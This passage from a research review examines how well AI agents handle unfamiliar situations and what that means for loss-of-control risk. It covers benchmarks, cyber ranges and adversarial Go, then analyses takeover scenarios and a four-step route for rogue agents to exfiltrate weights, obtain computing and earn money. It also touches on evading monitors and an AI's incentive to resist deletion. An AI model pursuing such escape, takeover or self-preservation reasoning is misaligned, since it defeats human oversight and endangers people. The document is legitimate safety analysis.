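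Neither score shows how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. Six months passed between the release of the public games and Astra's test, long enough for a developer to generate and train on many similar games. The foundation built its private games to differ from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such training. But a model could still have practiced exploring strange grid worlds until exploration became routine. Opus 4.6 was tested when the games were new to everyone, so in that respect its 0.50 percent is a better measure of how a model handles unfamiliar games, though the early harness handicapped it.

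### How much of the difficulty was in seeing

The March scores may also understate how well models can discover hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its preview version had scored only 0.40 percent on the official test. The conversion was rough because some of the original puzzles are entirely spatial, but the result suggests that the model could often discover hidden rules when it did not have to find them in a picture.

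The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, citing the game on which Opus 4.6 reached 97.1 percent with a good strategy and the same kind of screen data. The model could therefore read that game's frames well enough when it knew what to do. The result is weaker evidence that a model can tell which patches of color are objects before it has any idea of the rules, and an engineered harness may also do part of the perceptual work.

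Some psychological theories of intelligence treat the ability to perceive and manipulate visual patterns as a separate factor, and others hold that a reasoning test must include verbal and numerical material as well as figures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses these theories to argue that ARC-style puzzles mostly test perceptual abstraction. Grouping the cells of a grid into objects is effortless for people but may be difficult for a model. If that's right, the same score can reflect different abilities in a person and a model.

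An agent that works through a command line rarely has to interpret colored shapes, so in early 2026 it may have handled unfamiliar command-line problems considerably better than the ARC-AGI-3 scores implied. By the same reasoning, near-perfect play in September is only modest evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar situations, such as a negotiation.

### Problems that nobody had solved

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system handles tasks that are new to it but easy for people, whereas open problems in mathematics are new to everyone. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them as especially significant and difficult.

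Each model got one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A problem counted as solved only if the model proved or disproved it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that took 15 hours and $218 to find. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. These attempts brought the total solved to five and cost more than $220,000.

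Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It solved three more in two of four attempts, one of three and one of three. All 172 attempts at the other problems failed. If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, about 7 percent on these totals, six successes in a row on one problem would be nearly impossible. Astra could solve some of the problems but apparently not most of them, at least at those budgets, so repeated attempts helped much less than the formula for independent tries would predict.

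A model might also fail this test because it has the right idea for one of the 68 problems but runs out of money while writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the standard library did not contain.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, whether by AI or by people. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The count can't be compared directly with the fixed-budget result. Before that release, Epoch AI complained that companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results, including how many attempts they made.

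Mathematics is in some ways a favorable field for handling novelty. The checker gives exact feedback, a failed attempt does no damage, and the literature offers many techniques. *ARC-AGI-3* claimed that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a field and an exact measure of success, and poorly elsewhere. The Erdős results fit the first half of that claim. Six months later, Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games became evidence against the second half, since the games drew on no existing field of knowledge and gave only sparse signs of success.

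### Attacks on networks that do not fight back

A game or a conjecture stays the same no matter how many times someone tries to solve it. Sol also beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended, but the enemies in that game do not learn from the player's behavior. The foundation acknowledges that the mechanics and goals of its own games are fixed and closed-ended. The closest thing to a test against people who resist is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into.

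The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known simulated cyberattack tests. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. That version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

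If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 percent success rate would mean about 96 percent reliability per step, and 60 percent would mean about 98 percent. Real steps vary much more, but the calculation shows how a small gain in practiced skill can double the success rate of a long attack.

AISI states that its test ranges had no people or software working against the intruder, and that a model was not penalized for setting off alerts. A model could therefore make mistakes that set off alerts and try again. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

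### Adding a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The attacking agents received an entry point and a set of objectives but no script. The defenders closed vulnerabilities, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. Some networks contained flags, pieces of data that an attacker captures to prove it got in. On others, the researchers counted the machines the attacker fully controlled.

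| Network | No defender | Most effective AI defense |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags captured | No flags captured |
| 30 machines | All flags captured | No flags captured |
| Military intelligence scenario | 16 machines taken | None taken |
| Enterprise scenario | 11 of 13 machines taken | 45 percent fewer taken, at a third of the speed |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that attackers fail once somebody reacts, because the defenders were removing weaknesses as well as changing the situation attackers faced. In one arrangement, a single defender had full administrator rights on every machine, and on the smaller networks the frontier model serving as defender finished its first round of repairs within 4 to 15 minutes of a 60-minute session. If those repairs closed every way in, even an attacker who improvised very well would have found nothing to exploit. The experiment shows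 that a defender with such access can protect a network, but isolating novelty-handling would require comparing attackers on a network where a way in remains but keeps moving.

Having a defender was also not enough by itself. On the enterprise network, a smaller model detected the intruder ten times faster than the frontier model. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as without a defender. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, one of which supplied the military and enterprise networks, so independent replication would be especially useful.

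Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also observed agents retrieving published solutions to the exercises. Such solutions can replace improvisation only on a static network, because they don't include a defender's response. The same paper cites an earlier contest in which LLM agents attacked and defended simultaneously, and neither side had a statistically significant advantage. That result is a reason to expect better models to help defenders too, if defenders deploy them.

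*BlueSTAR* (2026) tested this from the defender's side, on live networks that combine office computers with industrial equipment. One part of the system follows fixed rules and responds to unmistakable signs of attack within a set time. An LLM handles the rest by connecting weaker clues from different machines and times. The combination contained attacks that the rules alone could not, and it did no worse on the attacks that the rules could handle. The LLM was useful only after other software had reduced the raw security logs to a manageable list of clues. Like Doctor and colleagues' underwater vehicle, it could handle a complex environment because people had simplified its input.

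### How an adaptive opponent beat a superhuman Go program

Go offers a longer record of what happens when one side keeps adapting. KataGo, a Go program trained by playing against copies of itself, plays far better than any human. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker practiced against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses.

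*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that an attacking program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could defeat the attacker. Its main method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

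The attacker had rehearsed and did not have to improvise during a game. By contrast, self-play had prepared KataGo for opponents who play good Go, and KataGo had no way to correct its mistaken evaluation between losses.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that a retrained attacker could beat the updated program too. In 2024 Tom Tseng and others from the same group tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained the program on hand-built examples, alternated repeatedly between training attackers and defenders, and used a different type of neural network. Some of these defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the surrounded ring.

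KataGo is a specialized program and cannot reason in words about why it lost, as an LLM agent might. But the case shows that a system can be far better than humans at a task it has practiced and still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. In a loss-of-control scenario, people who probe patiently may be able to defeat an AI system that works from a fixed repertoire, but an AI monitor that defenders leave unchanged for months is just as vulnerable to probing.

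### Whether February's judgment still stands

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Most of the evidence at the time supported this, and the first ARC-AGI-3 scores seemed to confirm it a month later. By September, the judgment no longer held for small worlds with stable rules, where an agent can experiment and remember what it learned. Astra adapted to these worlds more efficiently than most of the people who completed them.

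Results against opponents have not overturned the February judgment in the same way. The AISI ranges had no opponents. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues included them, the attackers did much worse, but the study's design cannot fully separate the reasons. Those attackers also predate Astra. The September scores therefore don't prove that current agents can outmaneuver responders, but citing the February judgment without the later results would be misleading.

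### From tests to real settings

All these results come from artificial settings. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how far such results can be trusted for this purpose. They took 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to active loss of control, including strategic deception, persuasion, self-preservation and situational awareness. Three of them independently rated each study on three questions:

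- Does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
- Does it cover the property's full range?
- Would the finding hold in real deployment?

They settled disagreements by majority vote and combined the ratings into a verdict on each property. No study was rated high on the third question. Most properties came out as "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the strength of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, and their results conflicted. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, partly because tests for it don't reliably distinguish self-knowledge from memorized facts.

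The review has limited direct bearing on the results above. It covers systems up to mid-2025, before any of the models compared here, and leaves out the passive form of loss of control. Novelty-handling is also not one of its eight properties. The three questions are still useful, and each applies to the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The games may measure vision as well as reasoning, they include no reacting opponents, and real environments, unlike the games, usually change while an agent thinks.

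Uuk and colleagues warn that artificial tests may systematically underestimate real-world risk. Tests of novelty-handling err in both directions. A bare harness, a $300 limit or having to write Lean can make a system look less capable than it would be with a determined developer's support. Ranges without defenders or penalties make it look more capable than it would be against an alert company, because they remove the obstacles that require improvisation.

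More realistic tests would narrow this uncertainty, but only up to a point. Uuk and colleagues observe that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities responsibly under fully realistic conditions. For example, nobody can responsibly release an agent onto the internet just to see whether security teams could catch it. The lack of convincing evidence that an agent could evade them is therefore partly due to limits on safe testing, and would persist even if agents already had this ability.

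## Rapid takeover

A rapid takeover has four steps. The AI gains a lead over everyone who could stop it, turns that lead into resources such as weapons or money, uses them before others can respond, and keeps what it has seized. How hard each step is depends on where the AI starts. In the classic scenario, a lone system starts with almost nothing and overtakes everyone. In a newer one, many systems of roughly human ability already run factories, networks or weapons when they turn against people.

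### A lone system that starts with almost nothing

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how a single AI system could take over in phases. Programmers first build an AI that helps to design AI. Once it does this better than they do, it improves itself repeatedly and acquires other abilities it needs, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. It then prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to cooperate, and strikes only when people can no longer stop it.

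In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a conflict with such a system to a game against a top chess program, which an amateur can be sure of losing without being able to predict the program's moves. But a chess program wins with skills it has practiced, under rules that neither player can change, whereas people who felt threatened by an AI could cut cables, close laboratories or bomb data centers. For the prediction to carry over from chess, the AI's advantage would have to extend to situations its training never covered. Those who argue that AI systems handle novelty poorly deny that it would.

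To gain its lead, the lone system has to make discoveries in AI research that no one has made before. Conditions for this are fairly good, because software experiments often produce a clear score, failures do little harm, and the system can run a great many experiments. Under the earlier grading, this step demands novelty-handling with time to experiment. The step becomes much harder if the developer's staff notice research they did not ask for, because they can then revoke the system's access or shut it down.

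Gaining the means is probably the hardest step. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence secretly spreading tiny factories that then produce nerve gas or insect-sized robots all over the world at once. Nobody knows how to build these, so the system would have to invent them, and it probably couldn't do so entirely in simulation. Physical tests need laboratories and supplies, and the people involved must not question what the supplies are for. The tests are also slow, and in Luuk's simulation this held back even an agent that always chose the most promising hypothesis.

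More familiar means, such as a known pathogen or stolen money, require less invention, but governments and banks have at least some defenses against them. Even the lone AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story relies partly on what people hand over. After it releases an engineered virus that causes cancers, people give AI systems more computing power and more work in the search for cures.

Speed can make the next step, acting before others respond, much easier. Suppose an attack disables a country's communications within an hour, and officials need a day to find out what has happened. During that day the attacker faces only the defenses that existed beforehand, so it can follow a plan prepared against them and has less need to improvise. This is a good reply to the claim that any takeover requires outwitting people who adapt. But a system that starts with nothing would need a very large lead or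 very good secrecy to gain such an advantage in speed, which makes the earlier steps more demanding. Surprises can also come from the physical world rather than an opponent, as they did for Langley's underwater vehicle.

To keep control, the system would have to deal with anyone still able to resist, such as submarine crews with nuclear missiles or military units that have disconnected their equipment from every network. These people would have time to think and strong reasons to try something new. The system would also need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. If it had killed or driven away the people who supply these, it would have to run the whole supply chain with whatever robots it controlled, and repair breakdowns it had never seen before.

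The lone system would therefore very plausibly need to handle novelty well to take control. Whether current systems can handle it well enough is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence is about the step of gaining a lead.

### How far AI systems can do AI research

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can together form a research operation in which each round of improvements makes the next easier, so the process doesn't require a single AI that rewrites itself. The key question is whether such a process can sustain itself with little human direction, and AI systems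 that only assist researchers don't yet show that it can.

That distinction also affects who gets the lead. If improvement depends on a whole company's research operation, the company's staff and its other AI systems benefit too, and the lone system may never get far ahead of them.

According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The figures use a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, where the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

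Claude models produced the figure by rating tasks. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A model might well overrate its own contribution. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could let them check for this.

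Even an accurate 26 percent would say little about speed, because the remaining work can hold everything up. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, people's review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

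1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before. If the index measured shares of working time, research would then be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

These figures don't show whether the tasks require novelty-handling. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this more directly. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent each paper's central question, and the teams, who had spent months on the same problems, graded its work as they would a conference submission.

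One question was about the personas LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for spreadsheet-like tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access.

The AI agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Only one of the obstacles they met in their software environment, a bug in the agent software, needed a human to fix it. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

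How the agents failed matters more here than their scores. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers' hypotheses, but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half its budget for model use. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the flaws that human experts later criticized, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In Langley's terms, they had the information needed to notice a problem but failed to repair it.

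Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were grading. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems, so the agent software probably wasn't the main cause. The experiment did not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and did much better than Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving a well-defined score, and AI agents have already beaten human experts at several such tasks. If that kind of work is enough to build much better models, an AI could gain a lead mostly by using skills it has already practiced.

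### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that AI systems alone could speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee this, because new ideas may become harder to find or experiments may have to wait for chips.

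In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale), a model gains about 6.5 points. So the product exceeds 1 if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, since 6.5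 × 0.15 is about 1.

They estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding agents had no clear effect on productivity, but Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

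With 9 percent, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. An initial improvement in algorithms then produces better AI, which leads to a further improvement about half as large. The next is about a quarter as large, so the process fades unless people add researchers or chips. The fourfold estimate is a self-report and probably too high, which would make the true product lower. But Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain and that the feedback seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

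Forecasters disagree too. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would more likely be confined to narrow abilities at first. AI systems might rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and other work that software can check, but make few of the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. A lone system could then be far better than people at hacking but still bad at improvising outside a computer. This would be only partly reassuring, because a narrow system might discover a better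 way of learning while trying to raise its benchmark scores, and its other abilities could then catch up quickly.

### Many systems already in place

The newer version of the scenario involves many AI systems of roughly human ability. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) points out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first human-level system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would use as much computation as running about 320 million copies for a year at 10¹⁴ operations per second each. Karnofsky argued that so many systems with human-like skills would endanger civilization if they shared the aim of disempowering people, even if none of them was smarter than a capable person.

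In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems run factories, investment firms and eventually weapons, and most of this works well. Sometimes the results are good only on paper, as when a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. People fix each fault and improve their monitoring, but they never reconsider the whole arrangement. In the end, AI systems take control of the sensors and records that people use to judge them, and use force against anyone who tries to regain that control.

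*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines the two versions. AI systems speed up AI research until they are far better than people at it. In the darker of its two endings, the government then lets the systems build a large robot economy, and they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons once the robots can do the work. The systems are superintelligent by the time they attack, but they still wait for people to give them factories.

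In Clarke and Martin's comparison of takeover scenarios, a system that already operates drones, factories and power stations needs less ability to take over than one that starts with nothing, because it doesn't have to win resources from people who want to keep them. Over many years, competition can lead people to give AI systems such positions for ordinary commercial reasons, and the seizure itself may then take only days.

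The earlier formula for a plan's chance of success shows how large this effect could be. The hypothetical plan with 50 steps, 20 of them unfamiliar, had a chance of about 0.0006 when the agent got one try at each step. Suppose 15 of the unfamiliar steps were ways of gaining access to networks and equipment, and people have already given the AI that access. The plan then needs only 35 steps and its chance rises to about 0.12, which makes it about 200 times as likely to succeed even though the AI is no better at handling novelty.

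AI systems in such positions would still face difficult steps, such as agreeing on a plan without anyone noticing. Copies of one model may hardly need to communicate, because they tend to make the same decision in the same situation. But developers can fake that situation in a test and see what the copies do. Systems from different companies would need to find and come to trust each other while under observation and without practice.

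How closely people would be watching is hard to predict, but Anthropic offers one example. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. The company flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people. With similar monitoring, agents planning in secret would mostly have to get past other AI systems, and if the monitor never changed, they could learn how it behaves.

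In a rapid takeover, the AI systems' first moves can be familiar ones. An AI that runs a port already knows how to stop the cranes, and an AI that flies military drones knows how to hit a target. The systems are less familiar with what follows, when operators shut down power, soldiers fall back on equipment without AI, and companies turn their other systems against the rebels. Experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that AI defenders with administrator rights can greatly reduce what an intruder achieves, but in this kind of takeover the rebels might hold those rights instead.

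Keeping control after a takeover is also easier for AI systems that already maintain the power grid and the factories, at least for the parts of that work they have practiced. They still have to deal with organized resistance and do any jobs that people did until the takeover.

| Step | A lone system with almost nothing | Many systems already in place |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining a lead | Novelty-handling, with time to experiment while nobody notices | Hardly necessary, because numbers and positions replace it |
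| Gaining the means | Novelty-handling, often with slow physical tests | Practiced competence, apart from secret coordination |
| Acting before others respond | A prepared strategy if the lead is very large, otherwise improvisation | Practiced competence at first, improvisation if the fight continues |
| Holding on | Improvisation, unless its technology is overwhelming | Practiced competence for upkeep, improvisation against resistance |

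These grades assume that people resist competently. If officials spend the first weeks arguing about whether an attack is under way, the AI systems could rely on a prepared strategy for longer.

### Whether a takeover has to work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people have to get the design of a superintelligence right the first time. Engineers can test their methods on weaker systems, but they can't learn from failing with one that could kill everyone. The AI has a similar problem, because it can't rehearse a conquest of the world. If it tries and fails, people will probably shut it down, examine its copies and watch its successors more closely. A takeover would then be a long plan that the AI could try only once, which is the worst case for a system that handles novelty poorly.

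However, a single failure need not prevent a takeover if people don't realize what the AI systems were trying to do. In Christiano's story, people patch the factory that colludes with its auditors and keep using AI systems everywhere else. AI systems can learn from each such incident which tricks people notice and how they respond. But the failures have to look like ordinary faults, which a failed attempt to seize an army would not, and do little enough damage that nobody abandons the technology.

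An AI can also practice the parts of a takeover separately. Developers already train models to find security flaws, write persuasively and manage long projects, all of which are useful in a takeover. Military planners could have an AI play thousands of war games, much as the poker program Pluribus prepared for human players by playing against itself. But war games leave out whatever their designers did not think of, and an AI that practices the parts separately gets no practice at combining them. It might be excellent at breaking into networks and running supply lines, and still not know what to do when a general it had counted on changes sides.

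People can't rehearse for a rapid takeover either. Governments have never faced a hostile AI that controls a country's infrastructure, so they would also have to improvise, and they are slow. The argument that a takeover has to work the first time omits this. The outcome depends on how well the AI handles the situation compared with its opponents, whose first responses might be poor. However, the opponents can survive more mistakes, because a government can keep fighting after it loses a city, while an AI that loses its data centers may be unable to continue.

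Another reply is that a single strong ability might be enough. Clarke and Martin describe a variant in which a fairly narrow system has one powerful trick, but this depends on society having some serious weakness, for example to an engineered virus or a new kind of cyberattack. The program that beat KataGo shows that finding one flaw can be enough in a game, but it practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo, and no AI has a copy of society to practice on. Any single ability may also have limits, as Clarke and Martin suspected of persuasion. A trick that brings down a government doesn't keep the electricity running afterwards, so it helps much more with seizing power than with holding it.

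The first-try argument is therefore strong against a lone system that needs new technology and meets resistance early, but considerably weaker against systems that have been doing most of the necessary work for years as part of their jobs.

### When an attempt would be rational for the AI

An AI with a chance of taking over might still decide against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analyzed what would have to be true for an attempt to be rational from the AI's point of view. The AI must be able to make plans, carry them out consistently and think of takeover as an option. It must also care about what happens in the world, far enough into the future for power to be useful. Its incentives must favor the attempt over the best peaceful alternative.

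Those incentives depend on five things: how satisfied the AI would be without a takeover, how much it values the world after a successful one, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be for it. A simple inequality captures most of this. Let S be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing along the way, F the value of failure, and B the value of the best peaceful alternative. If S is greater than F, an attempt with probability of success p is worthwhile when

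pS + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F) / (S − F).

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and the peaceful alternative 90, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If the peaceful alternative is worth 20, a chance just over 20 percent is enough.

Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and conquers the world to make sure it has done so. If it is already 99.9 percent sure, and a failed takeover would destroy the paperclip, it should try only if its chance of taking over exceeds 99.9 percent. In his view, the classic argument for AI risk assumes that takeover will be extremely easy and that there will be many ways to do it. An AI that is nearly certain to succeed has no reason to worry about failure, and if one method involves something it is unwilling to do, such as lying, it can choose another. When takeover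 is difficult or possible in only a few ways, much more depends on what the AI wants.

Weak novelty-handling makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed, which also gives a sensible AI a reason not to try. The AI would have more reason to hold back if it had a peaceful alternative that it valued. But an AI that expects its developer to delete or retrain it soon has little to lose, so it might accept poor odds.

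All of this assumes that the AI can judge its chances fairly accurately. A system that copes badly with unfamiliar situations may also be bad at predicting how it would do in one. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers, even though the others were far more critical. An AI with the same tendency could attempt a takeover that had no real chance of success, and if it already controlled weapons or hospitals, it could do great damage before it failed.

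### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

A takeover also requires that people lose power, which does not automatically happen when AI gains it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over others. If a scientist becomes rich by discovering a cure, both she and the patients can do more than before. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal, but this concerns power to do things. Bales argues that further assumptions are needed to conclude that people would be disempowered.

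He describes three forms this could take. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity no longer influences the course of civilization. An AI could cause any of these without wanting to control anyone, by taking land or energy that people need.

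An AI might want power over people because their work is useful to it or because they could threaten it. Bales notes that these reasons apply only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI below this range cannot control people, and one far above it may not need their labor or fear their resistance. If progress is fairly continuous, some AI systems will pass through the zone. But the zone may not exist, if every AI able to control people is already too capable to have any use for them.

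Systems that run factories but still depend on human technicians are the most likely to fall into this zone. They would have to force people to work, and unwilling workers find new ways to go slow, sabotage machines or organize. Keeping control would therefore be a long contest with opponents who react. The lone superintelligence would avoid this contest, but only if it could run an entire economy without people.

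How much an AI would have to control also depends on its goals. An AI that only has to give good advice about a stock within the next minute has little reason to govern the world, while one that wants as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop the second kind of goal. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

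Countries can often benefit more from their neighbors' work by trading with them than by conquering them, since war is expensive even for the winner. Bales suggests that an AI might likewise prefer trade, especially if several AI systems of similar strength exist and people could ally with some of them against the others. Trade would also demand less improvisation than conquest, because contracts and payments follow known patterns and a company that turns down one offer will usually listen to another. AI systems might still gain a great deal of power over people through trade, as lenders and large employers sometimes do.

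## Rogue agents getting out, copying themselves and paying for computing

A rogue agent does not have to defeat anyone at first, because nobody knows it exists. It needs somewhere to run that its developer and users do not control, and a way to keep running there. That takes four steps:

1. It leaves the environment where people put it, and takes its weights along or finds them elsewhere.
2. It obtains computing power, by renting a server or breaking into one.
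3. It copies a model to the new machine and starts it.
4. It earns or steals money for whatever it has to buy.

People do similar work every day and write about it at length online, so LLMs have probably seen a great many examples.

| Step | Ordinary work it resembles | What could make it unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Security testing, moving files between servers | A well-guarded network with no known flaw |
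| Obtaining computing | Opening a cloud account, or breaking in by a known method | Proof of identity, or a shortage of suitable servers |
| Copying and running a model | System administration | Very large models that need special hardware |
| Getting money | Freelance programming, or standard online fraud | Clients and banks that ask questions |

Getting out is the step that varies most in difficulty. The weights of a closed model such as Claude sit on servers that its developer guards. An agent working in a customer's software has no access to the weights, so it would have to break into those servers to take them along. An open-weight model only has to download its published weights. A closed model could also install an open-weight model and give it instructions, but a less capable system would then carry on the work.

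### Tests of the separate steps

AISI researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for these skills, in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four groups: obtaining resources, copying weights out without permission, installing a model on new computers, and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families.

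That score is lenient, because it counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7 percent of the time has an even chance of solving the task by this measure. But an agent that nobody has noticed might easily be able to try most of these tasks ten times.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models perform on 11 of the RepliBench tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The strongest models were best at obtaining computing and money. They had more trouble installing a model on new machines and keeping access to those machines.

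An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. The tasks were also simplified versions of the real ones, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

### A complete chain

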